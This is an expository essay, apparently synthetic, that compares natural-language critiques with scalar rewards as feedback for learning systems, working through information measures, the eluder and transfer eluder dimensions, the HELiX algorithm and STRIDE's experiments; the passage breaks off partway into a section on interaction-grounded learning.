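# When natural-language feedback carries no more information than a scalar reward

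## Rewards, critiques and three senses of "more information"

Reinforcement learning, the standard framework for learning by trial and error, scores a system's actions with a single number, called a scalar reward. People seldom teach each other this way. They point at the mistake, explain it, and suggest what to try next. Large language models can read such comments, and Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023) built *LLF-Bench*, a set of test tasks for systems that have nothing else to learn from. They called this setting learning from language feedback. A sentence often holds more information than a number, which is the usual argument for the setting. When it doesn't, a system that learns from comments does no better than one that learns from scores, and possibly worse.

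Call the system that acts the learner, and the person or model that writes the feedback the critic. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes one wrong answer from the training of a language model. The model had to find a path across a small grid without running into obstacles, and to write the path as a list of moves. For one grid it answered that no path existed, and it was wrong. Now imagine three kinds of feedback on that answer:

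- a score of 0;
- the sentence "this is wrong";
- a critique which points out that the move down to square (1,1) is allowed.

The model in fact received the critique. Its second attempt was "right, down, down, down", which was correct.

A learner gets exactly the same information from the sentence "this is wrong" as from the score of 0. The critique also locates the error. That difference mattered a good deal in this task. When the researchers trained the model on scores alone, using a common method called GRPO, it began answering "infeasible" for every grid and kept doing so. This is an anecdote from one task, and a score-only method that explored more might also have escaped that pattern.

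Putting feedback into words therefore doesn't guarantee that it carries more information than a reward. Cheng and colleagues recover ordinary reinforcement learning as a special case of their setting by using the feedback template "You've received a reward of X." They sort feedback into statements of how well the learner did, explanations of past behaviour, and suggestions for future behaviour. The first kind is a verdict, so a critique can carry more information than a reward only through explanations or suggestions, or through a verdict more fine-grained than the reward.

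### The interaction

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) models the setting as a series of rounds between a learner and its environment. In round $t$, the learner chooses an action $A_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$ and receives text feedback $O_t$, drawn from a distribution $f^*(A_t)$ that depends on the action. The action also earns a reward $R_t = r^*(A_t)$ between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees and which is used only to evaluate its performance. Similarly, people who comment on a draft rarely give it a score, and the text generator studied in *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) never finds out whether its own output was valid.

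The measure of performance is regret, the total reward that the learner has lost compared with always taking the best action:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( R^*_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[R_t] \right)$$

Here $R^*_{\max}$ is the reward of the best action and $T$ is the number of rounds. A learner that earns 0 for ten rounds, then finds the best action, worth 1, and keeps choosing it, has a regret of 10 no matter how many rounds follow. If a learner never improves, its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Researchers call a learner "no-regret" when its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

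*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) compares three feedback models for a learner that must give any one of several acceptable labels. Without the assumption that some rule available to the learner fits the data perfectly, the feedback model can determine whether regret stays constant, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, or grows in proportion to it.

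The natural baseline for language feedback is bandit feedback, where the learner sees the reward $R_t$ of the action it took and learns nothing directly about other actions.

To say what a learner can get out of a text, Xu and colleagues give it a set $\mathcal{H}$ of hypotheses. A hypothesis $\eta$ is a description of the task, complete enough to fix both the reward and the feedback that each action would get. For a film recommender it might be a paragraph about one user's tastes; for a video game, the logic of the game's code. One hypothesis, $\eta^*$, is true. Two rules connect hypotheses to the world:

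- The reward mapping $\eta \mapsto r_\eta$ gives the reward of every action if $\eta$ is true. The learner knows this rule. If someone handed it the right description, it could work out which action is best.
- The feedback mapping $\eta \mapsto f_\eta$ gives the distribution of feedback on every action if $\eta$ is true. The learner need not know this rule, since predicting a critic's exact words is hard.

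Instead of the feedback mapping, the learner has a hypothesis verifier, a loss $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ between 0 and 1 that measures how badly hypothesis $\eta$ fits feedback $o$ on action $a$, with 0 for a consistent hypothesis. It checks hypotheses against feedback, whereas "verifier" elsewhere in machine learning usually means a program that checks answers. A hypothesis can have zero loss on all the feedback so far and still be false. The feedback may be noisy, provided that whichever hypothesis is true fits it, on average, at least as well as any other.

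Xu and colleagues illustrate the verifier with a coin whose chance of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner calls heads or tails and is told "match" or "miss". If it calls heads and is told "match", the verifier gives the hypothesis "0" a loss of 1, since such a coin never lands heads, and the other two hypotheses remain possible. If it calls heads and is told "miss", all three remain possible, because each allows tails. If the critic adds that the coin seems tail-heavy, a verifier that can interpret the remark may count it against 0.5, giving the learner progress that "miss" alone did not allow.

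### A hidden solution with 64 candidates

The comparison with rewards is easier to follow in a larger example, a small case of a reasoning task from the same paper. The learner must find a hidden solution of 3 steps, each with 4 options labelled A to D. There are $4^3 = 64$ possible solutions, hence 64 hypotheses. The reward mapping $r_\eta(a)$ is 1 if all three steps of $a$ match the solution in $\eta$, and 0 otherwise. This example uses the simplest verifier, which gives $\eta$ a loss of 0 if it would have led to the feedback received and 1 if not.

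Suppose the hidden solution is B-D-A and the learner starts with B-C-A, whose second step is wrong. The table shows how many hypotheses remain after each kind of truthful feedback.

| Feedback on B-C-A | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|
| A reward of 0 | 63 |
| "This is wrong." | 63 |
| "The first mistake is at step 2." | 12 |
| "The first mistake is at step 2, which should be D." | 4 |
| "The solution is B-D-A." | 1 |

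There are 12 because step 1 must be B, step 2 can be any of the three options other than C, and step 3 can be any of the four, which gives $1 \times 3 \times 4$. The correction also fixes step 2, so only the four options for step 3 remain.

### Three ways to hold no more than a reward

The claim that a text carries no more information than a reward has at least three readings, and they can come apart.

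The statistical reading concerns the text itself, whoever reads it. Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, measures how far knowledge of $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$; anything after a vertical bar is already known. In this sense a text adds nothing to a reward when

$$I(\eta^*; O \mid A, R) = 0.$$

The condition means that a reader who already knows the action and its reward learns nothing more from the text about which hypothesis is true. In the 64-hypothesis task, "this is wrong" meets the condition, but "the first mistake is at step 2" does not. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) uses a quantity of the same form to measure the task information that remains in a report once a reader has seen a shorter annotation of it. In one of its examples, the annotation has fewer possible values than the report but loses no task information. Similarly, a critic can have a hundred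 ways of saying "this is wrong" that all convey the same verdict.

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so a text can add a lot of information. *STRIDE* (2026) points out that answers with quite different errors get the same score.

When the statistical condition holds, anyone who has the action and the reward could generate the text themselves, using random numbers if necessary. Statisticians call the text a garbling of the action and reward. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) sets out Blackwell's theorem, the classic result that one signal is a garbling of another exactly when an agent who sees the second can always do at least as well as one who sees the first, whatever the agent's goal and prior beliefs. So a critique that meets the condition can't be more useful than the action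 and reward, whatever the task and however clever the reader.

That theorem assumes a reader who makes the best possible use of whatever it sees. Real learners do not, and this gives a reading that is relative to the learner: the text holds more than the reward, but this learner extracts no more. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer the example of intercepted messages in code. By the ordinary measure the messages are full of information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code. To a reader who cannot break it they are worth almost nothing. Their remedy is to fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ be the smallest average error (in log-loss) that any rule in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves when it predicts $Y$ from $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y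 \mid \varnothing)$ the smallest error without $X$. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

In learning from language feedback, the verifier similarly limits how much a learner can get from a critique. If the critic writes "the first mistake is at step 2" but the learner's verifier responds only to the word "mistake", the learner is left with 63 hypotheses instead of the 12 that would remain if the verifier also used the step number. If a verifier gives two hypotheses the same loss for every action and every text, no critique can help that learner tell them apart.

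A learner's limited computing power can also make a critique more useful. Computation can increase usable information, though not ordinary information. For example, a human reader can get more from a decrypted message than from the coded one. The model that declared the grid impassable had the grid in its input, so a learner with unlimited computing power would have found the path unaided. Neither the score nor the critique could have taught that learner anything about the grid. The critique helped because this model had not worked out the path itself. Much feedback on reasoning is probably informative only to a learner that has failed to think something through. In the 64-hypothesis task the solution is hidden from the learner, so the two readings remain distinct.

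In the last sense, which is relative to the decision, the learner extracts more from the text than from the reward but chooses no better. Suppose that the marker could be strict or lenient, which with the 64 possible solutions makes 128 hypotheses, and that both markers would give the same rewards. The comment "this is wrong, and I take off marks for untidy layout" identifies the strict marker, so it leaves 63 hypotheses, whereas a reward of 0 would have left 126. But both leave the same 63 solutions, so the learner's next guess is no better (unless later comments mean different things from different markers).

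A learner that must choose between two signals can make worse decisions with the more informative one. Rauh and colleagues construct a case with three states and two bets. One bet pays 1 in state 1, the other pays 1 in state 2, and neither pays anything in state 0. Their probabilities imply that one signal carries about 0.66 bits of information about the state and the other about 0.31. Yet an agent making the best use of the more informative signal earns 3/8 on average, compared with 1/2 for the other. The more informative signal is good at identifying state 0, where the agent's choice makes no difference.

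Conversely, a text that names the best action settles the decision at once, even if it doesn't reveal what any other action would earn. Xu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension, fails in such a case because it is infinite even though the learner needs only one step.

### Less than a reward

Text that carries no more information than a reward may carry less. The statistical condition above takes the reward as already known, so random text satisfies it, as does an accurate "this is wrong". But in the protocol the learner does not see the reward and can learn about the quality of its action only from the text. Random text provides no information about that quality. For text to match the reward, the learner must also be able to determine the reward from it.

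An unreliable critic falls in between. *DIANOIA* (2026) proves that a textual verdict that is sometimes mistaken carries strictly less information than the true one. If half of all answers are right and the critic misjudges one in ten at random, its verdicts carry about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for a true reward. The paper therefore favors running code against tests, where they exist, over asking a model to judge the answer.

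False detail can do more harm than a missing verdict. Suppose the critic wrongly says that the first mistake in B-C-A is at step 1. A learner that trusts this comment narrows its hypotheses to 48, compared with the 63 that a reward of 0 would leave, but rules out the true solution.

### Three views of what language feedback is worth

On one view, critiques teach more than rewards because they locate and explain errors. Formal work by Xu and colleagues supports this view, as do experiments such as *Critique-GRPO* (2025), in which training on critiques and scores together beat training on scores alone across eight reasoning tasks. A second view holds that the useful content of feedback is a reward. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), the learner never sees the reward and must recover it from a rich feedback signal. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022)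 assumes that, once the action and reward are fixed, the feedback is independent of the context in which the learner acted. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) takes a related approach to free comments, reducing them to positive or negative sentiment about features of the task and inferring the teacher's reward function from that. A third view holds that a critique is useful only to the extent that its reader can check it. This view emphasizes a condition that *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) identifies in the formal guarantees for language feedback, which is access to a reliable way of verifying the signal.

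The three views differ on whether a critique contains more information than its verdict, whether the learner's hypotheses link the feedback to the reward, and whether the learner can use the critique.

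## The view that critiques teach more than rewards

The strongest case for critiques rests on a count of how many times a task can surprise a learner that remembers everything it has seen. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced such a count, the eluder dimension, in 2013 for learning from rewards. Xu and colleagues adapt it to feedback in words. In their main example, the count grows exponentially with the length of the task when the learner sees only rewards, but is constant when the critic states the answer.

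### Surprises in rewards

Take a class $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions, any of which might be the true one, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. An action $a$ is $\varepsilon$-dependent on earlier actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ if every pair of functions $r, r'$ in the class with

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(r(a_i) - r'(a_i)\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2$$

also has $|r(a) - r'(a)| \le \varepsilon$. If some pair breaks this rule, $a$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of the earlier actions. The eluder dimension $\dim_E(\mathcal{R}, \varepsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$, every action is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it.

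The condition on the sum picks out pairs of functions that past rewards haven't separated. Because the squared gaps add up, enough small gaps can separate two functions. With a tolerance of 0.2, a gap of 0.1 on one past action is too small, but gaps of 0.1 on five past actions are enough. The other inequality requires the two functions to agree on $a$ as well. If every such pair does, the learner can't learn much from trying $a$. A single pair that disagrees on $a$ makes it independent, so the measure describes the worst case.

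The clause "for some $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$" keeps a stricter tolerance from lowering the dimension and making a task look easier. Suppose two functions differ by 0.2 on a past action and by 0.5 on the next one. The next action is a surprise at a tolerance of 0.3 but not at 0.1, because at 0.1 the past action has already separated the functions.

*A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) describes a sequence of actions in which, at every point, some function fits all the earlier data but is still far from the truth on the next action. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) accordingly treats the eluder dimension as a limit on how long uncertainty can persist.

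In the task with 64 possible solutions, 54 candidates remain after ten wrong guesses. The reward functions for any two of these candidates give the same rewards for all ten guesses but different rewards for the two candidates themselves. The dimension is 63 because only one function is left after 63 wrong guesses, so the reward for the last action is already known.

More familiar measures, such as the VC dimension, the standard measure for learning from labelled examples, don't reflect this difficulty. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gives an example whose eluder dimension is $n$ but whose VC dimension is 1. The 64 reward functions also have a VC dimension of 1. The VC dimension shows only that exploring could yield useful information, whereas learning by trial and error requires a guarantee that it will.

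But a high eluder dimension doesn't prove that learning from rewards is inefficient. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that the dimension is exponential for a single ReLU neuron, a basic unit of neural networks, and that a different algorithm does better on that class than the dimension suggests. In the hidden-solution task, however, if all 64 solutions are equally likely, no strategy that relies only on right-or-wrong rewards can average fewer than 32.5 tries.

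### The same count with feedback in words

Xu and colleagues keep this structure and change the evidence. Earlier actions now supply comments in place of rewards, and the hypothesis verifier does the work of separating rivals. Let $m_{\eta'}(a, \eta)$ be the average loss that the verifier gives hypothesis $\eta$ for comments on action $a$ when $\eta'$ is true. The extra loss of $\eta$ is the amount by which this exceeds the lowest average loss that any hypothesis $h$ gets on the same comments:

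$$\Delta_{\eta'}(a, \eta) = m_{\eta'}(a, \eta) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} m_{\eta'}(a, h).$$

An action $a$ is $\varepsilon$-transfer dependent on $a_1, \dots, a_n$ if every pair of hypotheses $\eta, \eta'$ with

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_{\eta'}(a_i, \eta) \le \varepsilon^2$$

also has $|r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)| \le \varepsilon$.

We can read $\eta'$ as the true description of the task and $\eta$ as a rival. Subtracting the lowest average loss removes the noise that no hypothesis can explain. If even the best description has an average loss of 0.1, a rival with a loss of 0.1 fits the comments equally well. When the whole sum is small, the rival fits all the comments so far nearly as well as the best description does. The remaining inequality concerns rewards, so the learner has to use what it learned from comments to predict rewards.

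The transfer eluder dimension $\dim_{TE}(\mathcal{H}, \ell, \varepsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is transfer independent of the actions before it, again for some $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$. If the dimension is small, a few comments are enough to determine the actions' rewards. It is infinite when the feedback is random text.

### Four kinds of feedback on one task

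In the general form of the hidden-solution task, an answer has $L$ steps with $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert$ options each. Xu and colleagues calculate how the dimension grows under four kinds of feedback. The table also gives the values of their formulas for two task sizes, without constant factors.

| Feedback | Order of the dimension | $L=3$, $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert=4$ | $L=10$, $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert=4$ |
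|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^L$ | 64 | 1,048,576 |
| Number of the first wrong step | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert L$ | 12 | 40 |
| Correction of the first mistake | $L$ | 3 | 10 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 | 1 |

With the simplest verifier (a loss of either 0 or 1), the exact values for the small task are 63, 9, 3 and 1.

A learner that hears only "right" or "wrong" has to try whole answers one at a time. If it is told the number of the first wrong step, it can work out each step before moving to the next. When the solution is B-D-A, it may try three wrong options at each of the three steps, for at most nine wrong answers. If the feedback also corrects the wrong step, the learner makes at most one mistake at each step, however many options there are. A full demonstration gives it the whole solution.

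The verifiers for corrections and demonstrations have to penalize mismatches. Write $s_j(\eta)$ for step $j$ of the solution under hypothesis $\eta$, and $a^*_\eta$ for that whole solution. If the critic reports that the first mistake in $a = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$ is at step $l$, which should be $s^*_l$, a suitable loss is

$$\ell(a, o, \eta) = \frac{1}{L}\left( \sum_{j=1}^{l-1} \mathbb{1}\{s_j(\eta) \ne s_j\} + \mathbb{1}\{s_l(\eta) \ne s^*_l\} \right).$$

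For a demonstration $o$, the loss is $\ell(a, o, \eta) = \mathbb{1}\{o \ne a^*_\eta\}$. The paper's appendix prints both formulas with $=$ instead of $\ne$, which would penalize the true hypothesis for agreeing with the critic. The surrounding argument makes sense only with $\ne$.

The definition also has to be read more narrowly than its wording suggests, with one hypothesis in each pair being the true one, so that the comments come from the real task. The lower values hold under this reading. If both hypotheses may be false, the dimension stays exponential for step numbers and for corrections, at least 48 and 16 respectively in the small task. This is because two false hypotheses can share their first two steps and differ only at the third, and comments on answers that depart from them earlier never separate the two. The loose wording doesn't affect the regret guarantee, because its proof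 uses only pairs that include the true hypothesis. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* likewise defines the ordinary eluder dimension relative to a fixed true function.

Xu and colleagues give a second example with an even wider gap. The learner must find a hidden string of $L$ zeros and ones, and earns 1 for the exact string and 0 for anything else. Learning from rewards takes about $2^L$ tries, which is over a million for 20 bits. A critic who marks each bit as correct or incorrect reveals the whole string after one try, because the learner can flip the incorrect bits. The paper gives the transfer eluder dimension as 1, which is exact for a verifier that assigns a loss of 1 to any mismatch. With the paper's own loss, which averages mismatches over the bits, the clause about $\varepsilon'$ raises the dimension to $L$, still far smaller than $2^L$.

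How much critiques add depends on how coarse the competing reward is. Both examples compare detailed comments with an all-or-nothing reward, which accounts for much of the exponential gap. If the reward were the fraction of correct bits, the learner could flip one bit at a time, see whether the score rose or fell, and find the string in at most $L + 1$ tries. Such a reward is a linear function of the bits, and *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* explains that the eluder dimension of linear functions grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Learning from critiques would still be faster, taking two tries instead of up to 21 for 20 bits, but the advantage would no longer be exponential.

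### Why informative feedback should be no harder

The examples show that language can help a great deal. Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result, that under one condition it can't make the learning problem harder. They call feedback discriminative if the verifier can use it to separate the true hypothesis from any hypothesis that predicts a different reward. Formally, there must be a constant $C_F > 0$ such that, for every action $a$ and hypothesis $\eta$,

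$$|r_{\eta^*}(a) - r_\eta(a)|^2 \le C_F \, \Delta_{\eta^*}(a, \eta).$$

The left side is the square of the hypothesis's error about the reward. The right side is a constant, $C_F$, times the extra loss the hypothesis gets for fitting the comments badly. If a hypothesis is wrong about a reward by 1 but gets an extra loss of only 0.1, then $C_F$ must be at least 10.

Their Proposition 1 states that for discriminative feedback

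$$\dim_{TE}(\mathcal{H}, C_F\,\ell, \varepsilon) \le \dim_E(\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{H}}, \varepsilon),$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the set of reward functions that the hypotheses allow. The proof is short:

1. Take the longest sequence of actions that counts towards the transfer eluder dimension, at some tolerance $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$.
2. For each action in it, some rival to the true hypothesis has a total extra loss of at most $\varepsilon'^2$ on the earlier actions, after multiplication by $C_F$, yet misjudges the reward of the current action by more than $\varepsilon'$.
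3. Because the feedback is discriminative, the rival's squared reward errors on the earlier actions also add up to at most $\varepsilon'^2$.
4. So the rival would have survived the earlier rewards too, and the current action would surprise a learner that saw only those rewards.
5. The whole sequence therefore counts towards the ordinary eluder dimension, which must be at least as long.

Anything that remains uncertain after discriminative comments would also remain uncertain after rewards, since a learner could always extract a score from such comments and ignore the rest. However, discriminative comments are not necessarily more informative than rewards. In the 64-solution task, feedback consisting only of "this is wrong" or "this is right" is discriminative, and its dimension is 63, the same as the reward's.

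The proposition does not cover all useful feedback. Xu and colleagues classify comparisons between two actions, and expert demonstrations in general, as non-discriminative because they can show what to do without showing the reward for each action. The demonstration in the hidden-solution task is an exception because only one answer there receives any reward.

### HELiX

A low dimension is of little use without an algorithm that exploits it. Xu and colleagues provide one, called HELiX (short for Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration). It starts with a random action, then repeats three steps:

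1. **Update the consistent set.** HELiX computes each hypothesis's average loss on all the feedback so far. It keeps the hypotheses whose average is within a small margin of the lowest and discards the others for good.
2. **Check for consensus.** It looks for an action that is optimal under every hypothesis still in the set. If there is one, HELiX takes it.
3. **Otherwise, explore optimistically.** It picks the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the action which that hypothesis recommends.

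In the hidden-solution task, suppose the learner tries B-C-A and the critic says the first mistake is at step 2. Twelve hypotheses remain, each with a different best answer and a predicted reward of 1 for that answer. There is no consensus, so HELiX has to break the tie and might try B-A-A. If the critic instead reveals the whole solution, the remaining hypotheses all have the same best answer and exploration stops.

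Optimism is a standard principle in learning from rewards. An optimistic learner either earns the high reward it expected or finds out by trying that it was wrong, provided the feedback exposes the error. The consensus check matters when the remaining hypotheses differ in ways that don't affect the choice. A learner that knows the answer is B-D-A has no reason to keep investigating whether the marker is strict or lenient. Once the remaining hypotheses agree on the choice, the learner loses nothing in later rounds, as long as the true hypothesis is among them.

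HELiX's regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$T^{3/4} \left(\log N\right)^{1/4} \sqrt{\dim_{TE}(\mathcal{H}, \ell, \varepsilon_T)},$$

leaving out further logarithmic factors. Here $N$ is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart, and $\varepsilon_T$ is a tolerance that may shrink as $T$ grows. Because $T^{3/4}$ grows more slowly than $T$, HELiX is a no-regret learner.

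The exponent comes from noise, because HELiX must tolerate some excess loss to avoid discarding the true hypothesis after a few misleading comments. If $\beta_T$ is the total excess loss allowed over $T$ rounds, the main part of the regret is proportional to $\sqrt{\beta_T \, T}$ times the square root of the dimension. If all that is known about the verifier's loss is that it lies between 0 and 1, the allowance has to grow like $\sqrt{T}$, so the regret grows like $\sqrt{\sqrt{T} \cdot T} = T^{3/4}$. If the loss is a squared error, the allowance can stay almost constant and the regret grows like $T^{1/2}$, the usual rate for learning from rewards. Over 10,000 rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is 1,000 and $T^{1/2}$ is 100.

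The faster rate gives limited support to the view that critiques teach more than rewards, because the learner treats language as a reward in the case that Xu and colleagues prove in full. The theorem assumes a known rule $g$ that maps each comment to a number whose average equals the reward. The verifier's loss is the squared difference between that number and the reward that a hypothesis predicts, so the verifier ignores everything else in the comment. Xu and colleagues expect the rate to hold for the wider class of strongly convex losses, but they have not fully proved this.

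For richer verifiers, the slower rate offsets part of the gain from a lower dimension. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the language guarantee is better than a standard reward guarantee only while $T$ is below the square of the ratio between the two dimensions. With ten steps and four options, that ratio is about 35,000 for step-number feedback, so the language guarantee is better for roughly 1.2 billion rounds. In the three-step task, the ratio is 7 and the crossover comes at round 49, when both bounds are still too loose to be informative. The slower rate may come from the proof more than from the feedback. Without noise, the problem disappears because HELiX can discard a hypothesis at the first inconsistency, and the proof shows that the number of wrong answers is at most the dimension.

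These guarantees are all upper bounds on regret, so they don't show that a task with a high transfer eluder dimension must be hard. Xu and colleagues give an example of one that isn't. The exponential advantage in the hidden-solution task still holds, because one can count the tries directly.

### Tests in Battleship and Minesweeper

No language model can list every hypothesis about a task, so Xu and colleagues built an approximation of HELiX from prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2), a 2024 model. In each round, the model writes up to three hypotheses about the game and proposes an action for each. Given another prompt, it scores every action under every hypothesis from 0 to 1. If one action has the top score under all the hypotheses, the program plays it. Otherwise, the program plays the action with the highest single score and breaks ties by choosing the one the model wrote first. An action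 usually scores close to 1 under the hypothesis that suggested it, so ties are probably common, and some of the apparent exploration may just follow the model's first idea.

The researchers tested this program on two games:

- In Battleship, the model has 20 turns to sink three ships, of 5, 4 and 3 cells, on a hidden grid. After each shot it learns whether it hit, which type of ship it hit, and what the board looks like so far. The test used 20 layouts.
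- In Minesweeper, it has 20 turns to uncover all the safe cells without hitting a mine, and sees a partly revealed map after each move.

The researchers scored both games with rewards the model never saw, such as 0.5 for hitting a ship without sinking it. They compared HELiX with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the same model reasons to one hypothesis and one action, and with a version of HELiX that skips the consensus check. HELiX collected more reward than either alternative in both games, and its lead over chain-of-thought prompting was especially large in Minesweeper.

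HELiX also used far more tokens than chain-of-thought prompting, about 2.8 million against 0.7 million in Battleship (a factor of 4.02) and 3.73 times as many in Minesweeper. The version without the consensus check used about 4.5 times as many as the baseline in both games, so the check reduces token use as well as improving play. But without a baseline that uses four times as many tokens in a simpler way, such as voting among several answers, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the algorithm and how much from extra computation.

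The tests provide no evidence on whether text teaches more than rewards, because every version of the program received the same text and none received only the score. They do suggest that a model makes better use of the same feedback when it considers several hypotheses before it acts. The feedback is also not much like a critique, because a map of hits and misses is an observation of the world, not a judgment of the learner's move or an explanation of what was wrong with it.

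The researchers also checked an assumption behind the guarantee, that the true hypothesis stays in the consistent set. They went through 10 Battleship games by hand and found it among the model's candidates at about 96% of steps. This is encouraging, but the candidates are much looser than the hypotheses in the theory. A formal hypothesis fixes the reward of every possible shot, whereas the model writes things like "the ship probably extends to the left". One hypothesis in the paper's sample transcript refers to a 2-cell ship, which isn't among the ships in the game's description. The program also writes new candidates each turn, so, unlike the formal algorithm, it can recover a true hypothesis that it has dropped.

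### The bottleneck argument

A different argument for critiques starts from the limits of scores. *STRIDE* calls a scalar reward an information bottleneck. Let $Z$ stand for the correct reasoning that the learner needs and $R$ for the score. Then

$$I(R; Z) \le H(R),$$

where $H(R)$ is the entropy of the score, a measure of how unpredictable it is. However complicated the error, a score can't tell the learner more than the score itself contains. The paper illustrates this with two wrong steps in solving $2x + 5 = 13$. One student writes $2x = 13 + 5$, while another jumps straight to $x = 3$. Both steps get a score of 0.2. A comment can point out that the first student moved the 5 across with the wrong sign and that the second left out the algebra.

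The inequality is correct, and it limits a right-or-wrong score to one bit. *STRIDE* also argues that a score has one dimension while a chain of reasoning has many. This argument is weaker, because a number with enough digits can encode a whole paragraph. Scores are limited instead because graders use few distinct values, and use them to rate quality rather than describe errors.

More importantly, the argument limits only the score. It sets no minimum for the critique. "This is wrong" throws away the difference between the two algebra mistakes just as thoroughly as 0.2 does. To show that a critique does better, one has to look at what that critique contains. In the hidden-solution task this is easy to calculate. If all 64 solutions are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 6 bits. Feedback on the learner's first guess supplies, on average:

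- 0.12 bits if it is a right-or-wrong reward, or the same verdict in words;
- 1.06 bits if it gives the number of the first wrong step;
- 2.63 bits if it also corrects that step;
- all 6 bits if it gives the full solution.

The reward carries well under its one-bit limit because the learner could already predict that its first guess would be wrong. The other figures depend on the critic being truthful and specific, which the bottleneck argument assumes.

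*STRIDE*'s experiments are more informative on this point than its inequality. The method trains two language models together. One writes solutions to mathematics problems in steps, and the other comments on each step. When the solver fails, the program restarts it at the first step that the critic marked as wrong, or at every step up to that point, with or without the comments. These are the resulting accuracies on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in percent:

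| Where the solver restarts | Without comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
| At the marked step only | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| At every step up to the marked one | 79.1 | 84.6 |

Training on final scores alone gave 74.6. The comments added 3.7 points in one setting and 5.5 in the other. The restarts without comments already use the critic's judgment of where the error lies, so these gains come from what the comments say beyond the error's location.

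A rival method called TANGO also trains a critic that comments on each step, but converts the comments into a score per step before the solver learns from them. With a critic about as accurate as *STRIDE*'s, it reached 81.4, which is about two thirds of the 10-point gain over final scores. The two methods differ in other ways, including the restarts, so the remaining third doesn't cleanly measure the value of the words. Still, scores for each step can show where an answer goes wrong, and they can carry much more information than a single score for the whole answer.

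The critic's quality made a larger difference. With GPT-5 as the judge, the critic located errors correctly 8% of the time at the start of training and 68% by the end. When the researchers froze the critic at step 0, the solver reached only 75.2, 0.6 points more than with final scores alone.

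## The view that the useful content of feedback is a reward

In *STRIDE*'s comparison, a method that turned comments into a score for each step kept about two thirds of the gain from critiques. This is roughly what one would expect if a comment is mainly a wordy way of giving a score. The learner's objective is a high reward, so the only useful part of a comment is the reward it conveys, and the rest is phrasing, repetition or noise. Work on learning without visible rewards builds this idea into algorithms. Under its assumptions, one can prove that text of any length is no more useful to the learner than the reward behind it.

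### Goals and evidence

Much of the view's appeal comes from the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that we can understand every goal or purpose as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar signal that an agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions someone's goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis itself.

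If the goal is one fixed way of behaving, a suitable reward is easy to write down. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives +1 for the desired action in each state and −1 for anything else. Goals that consist of preferences between outcomes are harder to express as rewards. A sum of rewards represents them only if they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under risk, and an axiom of additivity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a reward function can't express goals that are incomparable or that lack a common measure. For example, an editor who finds a draft clearer but less accurate than the last one may have no rate at which to trade clarity for accuracy, but giving the draft a single score requires one.

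Even where the hypothesis holds, it is a claim about goals rather than evidence. In the task with 64 possible solutions, the goal is only a reward, but a critique can still narrow the search far more than a score can. Xu and colleagues also measure success by a scalar reward, so they can accept the hypothesis for their setting and still argue for critiques. The conclusion that the useful content of feedback is a reward requires a further premise about how the feedback is produced.

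### Learning to read a reward

Interaction-grounded learning supplies that premise. In each round the learner sees a context $x$, such as an image of a handwritten digit, and takes an action $a$, such as naming the digit. The action earns a hidden reward $r$ of 0 or 1 and produces a feedback vector $y$ that the learner sees. One motivating case is a smart speaker whose owner has idiosyncratic ways of showing pleasure or annoyance, and which isn't told which sounds mean approval.

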